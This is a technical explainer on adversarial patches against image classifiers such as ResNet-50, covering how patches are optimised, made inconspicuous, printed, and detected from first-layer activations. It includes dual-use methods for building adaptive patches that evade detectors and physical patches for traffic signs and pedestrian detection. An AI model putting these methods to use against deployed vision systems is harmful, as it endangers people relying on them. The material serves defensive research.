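# Adversarial patches against convolutional image classifiers, and detecting them from first-layer activations

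## What a convolutional classifier, a patch attack and a patch detector are

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set freely to change a model's output. It can be a printed sticker placed in front of a camera or a square of pixels pasted into an image file. The attacked model, called the victim model, is often an image classifier, a program that gives a picture one label, such as "banana" or "toaster", from a fixed list. A patch detector is a second procedure that checks whether the same picture contains a patch. Several detectors use the numbers that the victim model computes in its first layer.

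### The convolutional layer

A colour picture is stored as a stack of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns this stack into another stack using filters (or kernels), which are small blocks of weights that the network learned in training. Each filter slides across the input, and at each location the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The resulting numbers, one per location, form a new grid called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, which are its output channels. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large number where a bright area borders a dark one to its right, and a number near zero on a plain wall.

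A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location, and each output number depends on only a few nearby inputs. The output therefore keeps the layout of the image. An object in the upper left corner of the image affects the upper left corner of every feature map.

Two settings fix the size of the output. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and the padding is a border of zeros around the image. For an image n pixels wide, a filter k wide, stride s and padding q, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

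o = ⌊(n + 2q − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Detectors that work on the first layer usually add its channels together, as *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) and *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) do. The result is the first-layer activation map M, where M(i, j) is the sum over all channels of the output at row i and column j. M shows where filters responded but not which ones. An important neuron is a position whose value in M is among the k largest, as in *ScaleCert*, or is at least a chosen fraction β of the map's maximum, as in *SpaNN*, where β is called the saliency threshold. The detectors rely on activation concentration, the tendency of important neurons in a patched image to lie close together.

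How much of the picture can one position see? *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a derivation published in 2019, defines the receptive field as the size of the input region that produces one output value. After a single layer it equals the filter width. Each further layer l widens it by (k_l − 1) times the product of all earlier strides, so that for L layers

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · (s_1 · s_2 · … · s_{l−1}).

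Because the strides multiply, the receptive field grows quickly with depth.

### The geometry of ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It has been a common victim model in patch research. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels and a stride of 2. The software library PyTorch sets the padding to 3. For a 224×224-pixel image, the formula gives ⌊(224 + 6 − 7) / 2⌋ + 1 = 112, so the activation map has 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. Each filter spans three colour channels, so every number in a feature map is a sum of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 products.

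A patch of 32×32 pixels inside the image covers 1,024 of its 50,176 pixels, about 2%. The map position in column u, counting from zero, is computed from pixel columns 2u − 3 to 2u + 3, so a patch also affects positions centred a little outside its edge. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives the largest number of positions that a patch of width b can affect along one axis as ⌈(b + r − 1) / s⌉, rounding up, where r is the width of the receptive field and s is the stride. With b = 32, r = 7 and s = 2, this is 38 / 2 = 19. The patch therefore affects at most 19 × 19 = 361 positions, or 2.9% of the first-layer map, and the other 97% is unchanged whatever the attacker draws. Of the affected positions, the inner 13 × 13 = 169 are computed only from patch pixels, and the rest from a mixture of patch and picture.

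The position of a patch is much easier to read off the first convolutional layer than the last, because the receptive field grows with depth. It is 7 pixels wide after the first layer, 11 after the pooling step that follows and 19 after the next 3×3 convolution. By the last convolutional layer it is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. The final map has only 7×7 positions, and as Xiang and colleagues point out, a small patch lies within the receptive field of most of them. They add that a position responds far more strongly to the centre of its field than to the edges, so a distant patch may have little effect on it.

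Three operations sit between the first convolution and the rest of the network. Batch normalisation rescales each channel, the rectifier (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. The first two change the map's values but not its grid size, and max pooling shrinks the grid to 56×56. At the end, the network averages the final map over its 49 positions, computes a score for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Pr(y | x) denotes the probability that the classifier gives to label y on image x.

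### The attacker's problem in symbols

Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and true label y. Let m be a mask of the same size, equal to 1 inside the patch region and 0 elsewhere, and let z be the patch's content. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the region the patch replaces the picture entirely, and outside it nothing changes. Apart from the letters, this is the formula in *PatchGuard*, in *ScaleCert*, and in *CertMask* (2025).

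In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label y′ and looks for the patch that makes it most probable. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wrote this down for a universal patch, a single patch that should work on many images:

ẑ = arg max over z of E[ log Pr(y′ | A(z, x, l, t)) ].

Here A pastes the patch z into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as rotation or scaling. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient of this average, which is how much it would rise or fall with a small change to each patch pixel, and use it to improve the patch step by step.

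An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Byrd Victorica and colleagues use one loss for both targeted and untargeted attacks, −E[ log Pr(h(A(x, z)) ∈ t(x)) ], where h is the victim model and t(x) is now the set of outputs the attacker would accept, which is a single label for a targeted attack and every label but the correct one for an untargeted attack. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) instead maximises the cross-entropy, −log Pr(y | x′), for one image at a time, choosing the patch's location as well as its content. For a single image, both untargeted objectives favour a lower Pr(y | x′). They differ when the attacker averages over many images, because the cross-entropy can grow without limit on an image that the model already misclassifies, while log(1 − Pr(y | x′)), which the first loss maximises, cannot rise above zero. Xiang and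 colleagues note that untargeted attacks are easier to launch and so harder to defend against.

In the older and larger literature on adversarial examples, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. A patch attacker may instead change relatively few pixels, but by any amount. Han and colleagues argue that the patch constraint suits the physical world better, because changes in viewpoint and surroundings make a per-pixel bound hard to define. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, add that a physical perturbation must be strong for a camera to pick it up.

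A patch can produce first-layer values that a faint perturbation cannot. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the output of a first-layer filter with weights w can change by at most ε · Σ|w| at any position. If the attacker can set the pixels to any value between 0 and 1, as in a patch, the limit is Σ|w|. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, the first limit is about 3% of the second. These are upper limits, so how much real patches change the filter outputs has to be measured.

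A threat model states what the attacker wants, can do and knows. For patches, what the attacker can do covers their number, size, shape and location, and papers that share the same formula make different assumptions about these. *CertMask* assumes one rectangle of known size at an unknown place. Xiang and colleagues need only an upper bound on the size. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) takes the size as unknown, but much smaller than the image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) mainly considers a single square patch anywhere in the image, but also tests other rectangles and two patches at once. These details determine what counts as breaking a defence. Under the rule for attack papers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), defeating a single-patch defence with two patches shows a limit to its usefulness but does not break it.

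### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker can still make a patch by training a substitute model, optimising the patch against it, and hoping the patch also works on the real system.

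When there is a patch detector, an attacker can know about the victim model, the detector, or both. Many published tests give the attacker full knowledge of the victim model but none of the detector, so calling them "white-box" is only partly accurate. The clearer term for an attack that uses knowledge of the detector is "adaptive attack". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box.

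Against a patch detector, an adaptive attacker typically adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = (failure to fool the victim model) + α · (visibility to the detector).

The number α is the stealth weight. At α = 0 the attacker ignores the detector. As α grows, the attacker trades more of the patch's effect on the victim model for a better chance of evading the detector. The optimisation also needs usable gradients from the detector, and a hard threshold or a clustering step does not readily provide them.

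Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should assume an attacker who knows how it works, following Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which the algorithm is public and only a small, replaceable key is secret. A detector may draw fresh random numbers for each image, but its designers may not rely on the attacker not knowing how it works. They consider success against attackers who do not know of the defence a bare minimum, and tests against such attackers of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned against earlier defences and may fail on a new one only because they have not been adapted to it. This seems right for patch detectors, though the weaker test is still useful for ruling out detectors that miss ordinary patches, which are not worth attacking adaptively.

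### Detection, recovery and certification

A defence can promise different things, and success at one does not carry over to another.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues treat detection as a separate classification problem, in which the detector predicts whether an image has been attacked (label 1) or not (label 0). Their detector outputs a score between 0 and 1. If an image is flagged, the system can refuse to answer or pass the image to a person, but detection alone doesn't identify what the picture shows.

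Recovery means undoing the patch's effect on the prediction, usually by finding the suspected patch and covering it. *Concept-Based Masking* requires the classifier f to make the same prediction on the cleaned image as on the original, f(D(x′)) = f(x), where D is the cleaning step and x′ is the patched version of x. Xiang and colleagues require the true label y instead, which is stricter when the classifier misclassifies the original. They describe recovery as harder than detection. The defence has to locate the patch well enough to neutralise it, and enough of the object has to remain visible.

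A certificate is a proof about one image that covers every patch in the threat model. Han and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Certified recovery guarantees the correct label for every permitted patched version x′ of the image. Certified detection guarantees that for every such x′ the system either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds at a stated patch size. The proof does not cover larger patches, or a second patch if it assumed only one.

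### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags every image has a perfect detection rate.

Most detectors compute a score and raise the alarm when it reaches a cut-off τ, which is separate from the saliency threshold β used earlier to pick out important neurons. Lowering τ raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second as τ varies. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Two detectors with the same area can have quite different detection rates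 at the very low false alarm rates that a working system needs.

False-alarm rates have to be low because attacks are rare. A detector that catches 95% of attacked images and flags 2% of clean ones is right 96.5% of the time on a test set split evenly between the two. But if only 100 of 100,000 images carry a patch, the same detector raises 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is real.

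The detection rate also depends on which attacked images are counted. An attack is effective if it changes the victim model's output, and not every patch does. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patched images fool the classifier, and the detector flags 570 of those and 200 of the other 400. Its detection rate is 77% over all patched images and 95% over effective attacks. The second figure matters more to a defender, because a missed patch that changes nothing does no harm. For an adaptive attacker, the relevant figure is the share of images that the victim model gets wrong and the detector doesn't flag, here 30 in 1,000.

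## How a small patch takes over a network's prediction

### Universal patches

An adversarial image that fools a classifier as a file tends to stop working when someone prints it and photographs it from a new angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation to address this. The attacker raises the target class's average probability over many random changes of view. Each optimisation step samples some of these changes, computes the gradient through each one, and adjusts the pixel values along the average gradient.

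Brown and colleagues used a variant of this method to make the first universal patches, with "toaster" as the target class. Because their objective averaged over backgrounds as well as views, a patch could not depend on any one scene. An attacker could therefore make one in advance, without knowing where it would be used.

In "Adversarial Patch" (2017), Brown et al. optimised one patch against five ImageNet classifiers (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and tested it on all five. They also optimised patches against single classifiers and tested each only on the classifier it was made for. To imitate an attacker without access to the victim model, they optimised a patch against four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. The control was an ordinary picture of a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 test images. The optimised patches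 were far more effective than the toaster picture, so the classifiers were not just recognising a toaster in the image.

The patches had to be fairly large, however. According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), they had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time when the attacker has the model, and a disguised patch had to cover about 35%. On a 224×224-pixel image, 10% is a square 71 pixels wide.

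Position matters nearly as much as size. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) tested ResNet-50 by pasting ten published universal patches at every second pixel of the ImageNet validation images. They counted any change in the predicted class as a success. At random positions, a patch aimed at the class "plate" and covering 5% of the image succeeded on 39% of correctly classified images, and a version with a quarter of that area succeeded on 19%. The larger patch worked in at least one position on 84% of images, and the smaller one on 79%. Part of the effect of position is probably obstruction, since a square over the object hides it whatever its pattern. Placing the larger patch where a separate segmentation network was most confident of an object raised its success rate from 39% to 46%, without access to the victim model.

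### Patches made for one image

A patch can be much smaller if it only has to work on one picture. Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with 42×42-pixel squares on 299×299-pixel images, about 2% of the area, and put them near the corners to keep them off the main object. They optimized each patch using logits, the class scores that the network computes before converting them into probabilities, to raise the target class's logit and lower that of the class the network currently scored highest.

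In the single-image experiment, the patch could take pixel values that no image file can hold, which makes the attack easier. The network gave the target class at least 90% confidence in 79% of about a hundred trials. The target was the top prediction in 91%, and the network misclassified the image in 98%. But shifting a patch by a single pixel brought back the original prediction with high confidence. A patch moved to another picture also failed unless a wide border of the original picture was moved with it.

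Training on 100 images with random positions removed this fragility but made the patches somewhat weaker. With pixel values kept in the legal range, the patches made the target class the top prediction in 74% of attempts on unseen images and displaced the original class in 79%. The results varied greatly with the target class. Patches for "baseball" gave that class an average probability above 0.9 on most source classes, while patches for "volcano" rarely got above 0.3. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a class with a distinctive local structure is easier to fit into a small square than one that depends on overall shape.

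The supplement to *Saliuitl*, a method for detecting patches and recovering the prediction, gives a cleaner measurement of what optimisation contributes. It reports how often the test attacks succeed with no defence in place. The classification attacks are untargeted and specific to each image. The total patch area is always that of one 32×32 square, divided equally when there are two or four patches. On ImageNet, where the attacked network is ResNet-50, this is about 2% of the image. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes.

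| Patch | Optimised in this shape? | Success on ImageNet | Success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square | Yes | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two | Yes | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Four | Yes | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| One triangle | No | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The experimenters made the triangle by doubling the area of the finished square patch and cutting it in half along the diagonal, without optimising it further. The triangle covers as many pixels as the square and keeps half of its pattern at a larger scale, but its success rate on ImageNet is a tenth as high. An opaque, garish shape of this size therefore rarely changes ResNet-50's prediction by itself. Perhaps nine percentage points of the square's 90% success rate come from hiding or cluttering part of the picture, and the rest depends on pixel values tuned to that image and position. This is consistent with the *LaVAN* result, where shifting a patch by one pixel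 disabled it. A triangle optimised from the start would probably do far better than this one.

The supplement also reports attacks on an object detector, using a published patch that works across images. Reshaping this patch in the same way lowered its success on a set of pedestrian photographs only from 0.23 to 0.20. *Saliuitl* attributes the much larger drop in success against classifiers to those patches' dependence on a single image.

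Splitting the same total area into two or four patches helped the attacker. *Saliuitl* suggests that optimising several regions together may have a larger effect than optimising one. Random placement may also contribute, since four mirrored squares are more likely than one to land near the object.

### Does the patch win by being salient?

Brown and colleagues attributed their result to salience. An ImageNet photograph may show several things but has one correct label, so a classifier must learn to identify the most important item. On this account, the patch supplies stronger evidence for "toaster" than real objects supply for their own classes, and the classifier ignores the banana beside it. The toaster picture's poor performance fits this explanation, as does the appearance of the universal *LaVAN* patches, which contain small versions of fur, eyes and other features of their target classes.

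Karmon and colleagues tested whether the patch is the most salient thing in an attacked image. They changed all the pixels step by step along the gradient until the classifier gave its original answer again, then found the 42×42 window where the accumulated changes were largest. If the patch is the most salient thing, this window should lie on it. In a separate run, they pushed the image away from the target class. Over 1,400 image-target pairs in each condition, the window with the largest single change overlapped the patch in only 0.4% to 0.7% of cases. When they summed the changes in each window instead, the overlap was below 0.2% for patches with unrestricted values and a little over 5% for patches with legal ones.

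A window chosen at random would overlap a patch in the bottom right corner about 2.7% of the time, so most of these rates are below chance. This is weaker evidence against salience than it looks, because a gradient shows where a small change in the pixels would most affect the output, which can differ from where the current output comes from. Optimisation pushes a patch towards pixel values at which small changes no longer raise the target's score. At those values, the gradient inside the patch is small even if the patch supplies nearly all of that score. The experiment does show that gradient maps are a poor way to find such patches.

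Activation maps can show the opposite. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), maps from the last feature layer of a face-recognition model show almost all the activity on the patch. These are example images from a different task, but they measure the strength of the response itself. In this debate, "salient" has had at least three meanings, and a patch can fit one without fitting the others: noticeable to a person, important according to a gradient, and strongly activating.

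### Averaging lets a few positions decide

The last steps of a network such as ResNet-50 offer a more precise explanation. Each of the h × w positions in the final map (49 in ResNet-50) holds a list of numbers called a feature vector, f_ij. The network averages these vectors and multiplies the result by a weight vector w_y for each class y. Since both operations are linear, their order does not matter, and the logit is

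F(y) = (1/hw) Σ_ij f_ij · w_y + b_y,

where b_y is a constant. Each term f_ij · w_y is a local score, the evidence for class y at one position. The class with the highest local score at a position is the local prediction there.

Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, using patches that covered 3% of the pixels. The share of wrong local predictions rose from 59.9% on clean images to 84.4% on attacked ones, and 99.9% of the final predictions under attack were wrong. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the share of wrong local predictions rose from 15.3% to 56.4%, and 99.1% of the final predictions under attack were wrong.

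They identify two causes. The first is the wide receptive field of the final positions, which lets a small patch change many local predictions. The second is that the patch produces extremely large local scores for the wrong class, which can dominate the average. The ImageNet figures suggest that the second cause matters a great deal. Most local predictions were wrong even on clean images, yet ResNet-50 still classifies about three quarters of ImageNet images correctly, so the final answer must depend on the size of the scores rather than on a majority vote among positions.

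Suppose the true class leads the target by 5 points at 45 of the 49 positions, a total lead of 225. An attacker who controls the other four positions can overcome that lead if the target leads by more than 56.25 points at each of them. The averaging step does not prevent a lead of that size.

### Why the features at the patch become large

In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to show that a successful universal patch must produce unusually large feature vectors. A vector's size, or norm ‖f‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their argument combines the averaging step with a fact about receptive fields.

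With x, x′, y and y′ as before, let f_ij be the feature vector of the clean image at position (i, j), and d_ij the change that the patch makes to it. Consider a straight path from x to x′ along which the patch gradually fades in. The change in channel k of the feature vector is exactly the average gradient along the path, multiplied by the total change in the pixels:

d_ijk = E_γ[ ∇f_ijk(x + γ(x′ − x)) ] · (x′ − x), with γ running evenly from 0 to 1.

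Yu and colleagues then approximate the average gradient by the effective receptive field, which is the average influence of each input pixel on one output position over ordinary images. According to earlier theory, this influence is roughly Gaussian, and its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Under this approximation, ‖d_ij‖ is proportional to G_ij, the sum of the pixel changes, each weighted by the Gaussian centred on position (i, j). Because x′ − x is zero outside the patch, G_ij is largest at the patch and falls off steeply around it, so most feature vectors hardly change.

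The attack succeeds when F(y′) is greater than F(y). The clean image contains little evidence for the target, so Yu and colleagues drop that term and the constants b, which leaves

Σ_ij d_ij · (w_y′ − w_y) > Σ_ij f_ij · w_y.

The left side is what the patch adds to the target's lead, and the right side is the clean evidence for the true class. To turn this into a statement about norms, they assume that the two weight vectors are at right angles and that the target's is no longer than the other. Each term on the left is then at most √2 · ‖w_y‖ · ‖d_ij‖. They also assume that the clean features point exactly in the direction of w_y, so that each term on the right is ‖w_y‖ · ‖f_ij‖. Dividing both sides by ‖w_y‖ gives

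Σ_ij ‖d_ij‖ > (1/√2) Σ_ij ‖f_ij‖.

So the changes must add up to at least 71% of the total clean norm. If the patch could spread them evenly over the map, no single vector would need to be large. But the bell shape forces them together, and the largest change has to make up for the many positions that the patch barely reaches:

max ‖d_ij‖ / mean ‖f_ij‖ > (1/√2) · max G_ij / mean G_ij.

For ResNet-50, with a measured effective receptive field of radius 71 pixels, Yu and colleagues calculate a bound of 2.2, which means the largest change must be more than twice the size of an average clean feature vector. The patch's influence at its peak is about three times its average over the map. They tested the bound with *LaVAN* patches covering 5% of the image at random positions, and it held for 99.2% of the test images.

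The number is an estimate rather than a proven bound. It assumes that clean features are perfectly aligned, which exaggerates the evidence the patch must overcome and so raises the bound. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not generally reach these limits. The bell shape is also an average over ordinary images, and an attacker can search for pixel values that make the network respond unusually. Finally, the bound applies to the change in a vector, not to its resulting size. If a vector of average size changes by 2.2 times the average, the result could still be only 1.2 times the average if the change points the opposite way. The evidence for larger vectors comes from the measured norms, as the largest norm in the final map was clearly higher for attacked images than for clean ones.

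Yu and colleagues argue that a concentrated output from a convolutional layer may imply a concentrated input, because the inverse of a convolution also fades with distance. They then measured the ratio of the change caused by the patch to the average clean norm at the end of each of ResNet-50's four groups of layers. From shallow to deep, the ratios were 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39. (They used the mean change at the patch's centre because the maps of shallow layers are not smooth.) The effect therefore grows with depth, and at the shallowest point they measured, the change is about the size of an ordinary feature vector. These results give little theoretical support to detectors that use first-layer activations, and whether patches activate that layer strongly needs separate evidence.

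The best evidence that large norms cause the misclassification is that limiting them restores much of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues added a step after each block of the network that shrinks any feature vector whose norm exceeds α times the map's average. With α = 1.1, ResNet-50's accuracy under *LaVAN* patches rose from 0.3% to 59.5%, even though the attacker knew about the added step and optimised the patch against the modified network. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 73.3%, so patches still lowered the modified network's accuracy by about 14 points.

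Changing the patch's shape also supported the theory, though less strongly. A long patch spreads its influence more widely, so clipping should work less well against it. Accuracy with clipping fell from 58.3% for a square patch to 55.4% for a strip four times as wide as it was high. The theory does not cover patches made for a single image, because it assumes the patch's effect is nearly independent of the image. Clipping still gave 50.6% accuracy against these patches, and Yu and colleagues say the reason needs further investigation.

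Patches that hide an object from a detector may work differently, since they can succeed by weakening the evidence for that object. *AdvSerial* (2026) compared 525 real photographs of people with an adversarial texture and 525 without. Detection confidence was mostly above 0.8 for the clean photographs and ranged from 0 to 0.6 for those with the texture. *AdvSerial* attributes the drop to weaker person-specific features in the detector's middle and late layers.

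### Patches that are hard to see

People can easily spot the patches of Brown and Karmon. In *IAP* (short for "invisible adversarial patch"), Dutta and Zhang (2025) asked whether a targeted patch has to be so noticeable. Their attack is specific to one image and needs full access to the victim model.

The attack first chooses where to place the patch. Grad-CAM, a standard tool for explaining classifiers, produces a heat map of the areas that matter for a class by weighting each final feature map according to how strongly the class score depends on it. Dutta and Zhang compute this heat map for the true class and divide it by an estimate of how easily people notice changes at each pixel, which is low in busy textures and high in smooth areas. They place the patch where the ratio has the largest total, so it covers an area that matters to the classifier and hides changes well.

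The patch starts as a copy of the pixels already there. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the target class and lowers that of the true class. The loss also penalizes visible change, with more weight on pixels where people would notice it. Each step multiplies a pixel's three colour channels by the same factor, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its hue. The process stops when the target's probability reaches 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

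Dutta and Zhang tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with "toaster" as the target and a patch of 84×84 pixels, 14% of the image. The attack succeeded against ResNet-50 on 99.5% of the images. The patched area's structural similarity to the original was 0.94, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for the older attacks. In a study, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the attacked image of a pair 4.2% of the time, and 94.5% of the time for a simpler attack that limits each pixel's change to 16/255.

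Patches designed to be invisible need a larger area to work well. Against Swin Transformer Base, a network built on attention instead of convolution, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% with a patch covering 14% of the image to 72.2% with one covering 2%. Smaller patches were also easier to see, since the same effect has to fit into fewer pixels.

Patches therefore don't have to be salient to people. Dutta and Zhang argue that their patches are not salient to the network either. They computed a Grad-CAM map for each attacked image, and the map's highest point fell outside the patch for about 70% of images on average over four networks, but for only 53.7% with ResNet-50.

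The patch covers 14% of the image, so a peak placed at random would land inside it 14% of the time. On ResNet-50 the peak landed inside the patch in 46% of cases, more than three times as often. The patch may attract the peak, or the peak may often have been there already, because the attack deliberately puts the patch where the heat map for the true class was strong. Telling these explanations apart would require the same percentage for the clean images. The result does show that looking for the patch at the peak of a Grad-CAM map would often fail. The attack also got past most of the defences that Dutta and Zhang tried.

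The simpler attack in their comparison was easy for people to see, but it succeeded on 97.8% of images against ResNet-50 without changing any pixel by more than 16/255. Under that limit, a patch can change a first-layer output at most about 6% as much as a patch with freely chosen pixels could. A patch therefore doesn't need extreme pixel values if it is large enough and made for one image.

### What printing does to a patch

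Nearly all the success rates above come from patches pasted into image files. In a physical attack, someone also has to manufacture the pattern and a camera has to capture it, as Wei and colleagues explain in their survey. Changes in shape, lighting and camera resolution can weaken the pattern or destroy its effect. They also describe a three-way conflict between fooling the model, escaping human notice and surviving changes of scene, and existing attacks usually compromise on at least one of these goals.

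Brown and colleagues printed their toaster patch on an ordinary colour printer and tested it on VGG16, a model they had optimised it against. VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch beside them, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also had some effect on a phone app they had not optimised it against, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

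Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, tested printed patches on five real traffic signs. They designed the patches to blend in with the signs and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They photographed each sign with and without its patch from five angles and at distances of 1, 2 and 3 metres, which gave 75 pairs. Inception-v3 classified 67 of the clean photographs correctly (89.3%) and 34 of the patched ones (45.3%). When they aimed for one class, "pole", they succeeded in 26 of 75 photographs (34.7%). In digital tests on other images, the same method had produced wrong answers 99.6% of the time. The two tests used different pictures, but printing and photographing evidently weakened the attack considerably.

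Dutta and Zhang also report a small test of printed patches, with five kinds of object and five photographs of each. The average success rate was 70%, counting any wrong answer as a success. For this test they started the patch from a picture of a sticker rather than from the scene behind it, so the result does not show that an invisible patch survives printing.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes this kind of evidence, calling the field's physical testing unsystematic and saying that many studies present isolated successes, which hide a patch's limits. For example, the printed test in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) covered only four conditions, at distances of 40 to 54 centimetres. The detector mistook the original bottle for a chair in one condition and for a television monitor in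 another. With two new bottles, it still predicted "bottle", once with 81% confidence, but put the bounding box in the wrong place.

*AdvScene* (2026) points out that expectation over transformation helps an attacker make a more robust patch, but the pattern is fixed once the patch is on the wall, and its effect still depends on the camera's path, the distance, the angle and the surroundings. A single success rate averages over all of these. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) instead reports results for each combination of distance and angle, using 20 trials of a printed 24-centimetre patch for each. The attack was strongest from straight ahead and at 1 to 1.5 metres, and weaker at 30 degrees to either side.

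## Where patched images activate the first layer

Yu and colleagues found large features in the deep layers of patched images, but their shallowest measurement was about ten convolutions into ResNet-50. Justifying a detector that uses first-layer activations requires evidence from that layer. Most of that evidence comes from work by Han and colleagues and by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, who identified the important neurons in different ways.

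### The 200 strongest positions

Han and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation set and optimised one universal patch on all of them against ResNet-50. The target class was "toaster", as in the first universal patches by Brown and colleagues. They pasted the patch at a random place in each image, computed the first-layer activation map with and without it, and marked the 200 positions with the highest values.

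They then grouped the marked positions with MeanShift, a clustering algorithm that moves each point step by step towards the average of its neighbours within a fixed radius. Points that end up in the same place form a cluster. For a cluster of N positions (x_i, y_i) with average position (x̄, ȳ), they define the spread as

s = √( (1/N) · Σ_i [ (x_i − x̄)² + (y_i − ȳ)² ] ).

The spread of a group of positions is their root-mean-square distance from the group's centre, in units of map positions. A group of 200 positions scattered evenly over the whole 112×112 map would have a spread of about 46. If they were scattered over a 19×19 block, the spread would be about 8.

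The spread s was much smaller in patched images than in clean ones. About 75% of the patched images had a single cluster, and 99% had at most two. (Han and colleagues write "less than two", but they presumably mean two or fewer, since only about 75% had one.) More than 75% of the clean images had more than three clusters. Because s describes each cluster separately, it ignores the distance between clusters and understates how scattered the activations are in a clean image with several clusters.

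ResNet-50's geometry allows the 200 strongest first-layer positions to cluster at the patch but does not guarantee it. These positions are 1.6% of the map's 12,544. A 32×32-pixel patch affects up to 361 positions, so all 200 can lie in its footprint, although only 169 positions depend on patch pixels alone. A patch covering 5% of the image is 50 pixels wide and affects up to 28 × 28 = 784 positions, of which 484 depend only on patch pixels. If the 32-pixel patch activated the layer no more strongly than the rest of the image, its footprint would contain about 2.9% of the 200 strongest positions, or six, whereas a single tight cluster means it contains nearly all of them.

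A square patch must also be at least 23 pixels wide, about 1% of the image's area, to affect 200 positions, since ⌈(23 + 7 − 1) / 2⌉ = 15 and 15 × 15 = 225. If the patch is smaller, some of the 200 must lie outside the area it affects, however strong its activations are.

The difference in cluster counts is large but less informative for a detector than it looks. An alarm at two clusters or fewer would flag about 99% of these patched images, but the reported figures show only that its false alarm rate would be below 25%. The sample also has 10,000 backgrounds but only one patch, which was optimised on the same images used in the test. The result shows that this toaster patch stands out against almost any photograph, but doesn't establish that patches in general do.

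### Covering the concentrated area

If the concentrated area is the patch, covering it should undo the attack. Han and colleagues tested this on the images from the same set that ResNet-50 classifies correctly without a patch. When they covered the important neurons in one small window, accuracy hardly changed on clean images but rose sharply on patched images, where it had been extremely low.

In a related experiment, researchers placed a square patch at a random position in each of 10,000 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The patch covered 5% of the picture, and accuracy fell to 14.0%. Accuracy rose to 85.8% when they located the patch with their full detection procedure and covered that area. The procedure tries many covering windows and checks for changes in the predicted label, so the 85.8% figure does not measure how well the activation map alone finds a patch.

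The test shows that the concentrated area and the patch are in the same place, but not that the strong first-layer values cause the wrong answer. Covering the patch also removes any faint but well-chosen pattern in it, which may be the actual cause. The comparison with clean images is also uneven, because their important neurons lie in several clusters. One small window removes only some of those neurons, while in a patched image it can remove nearly all of them.

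A more precise test would weaken the first-layer activations under the patch without otherwise changing the patch's pattern. Yu and colleagues' clipping experiment was similar, but it acted on layers beyond the first.

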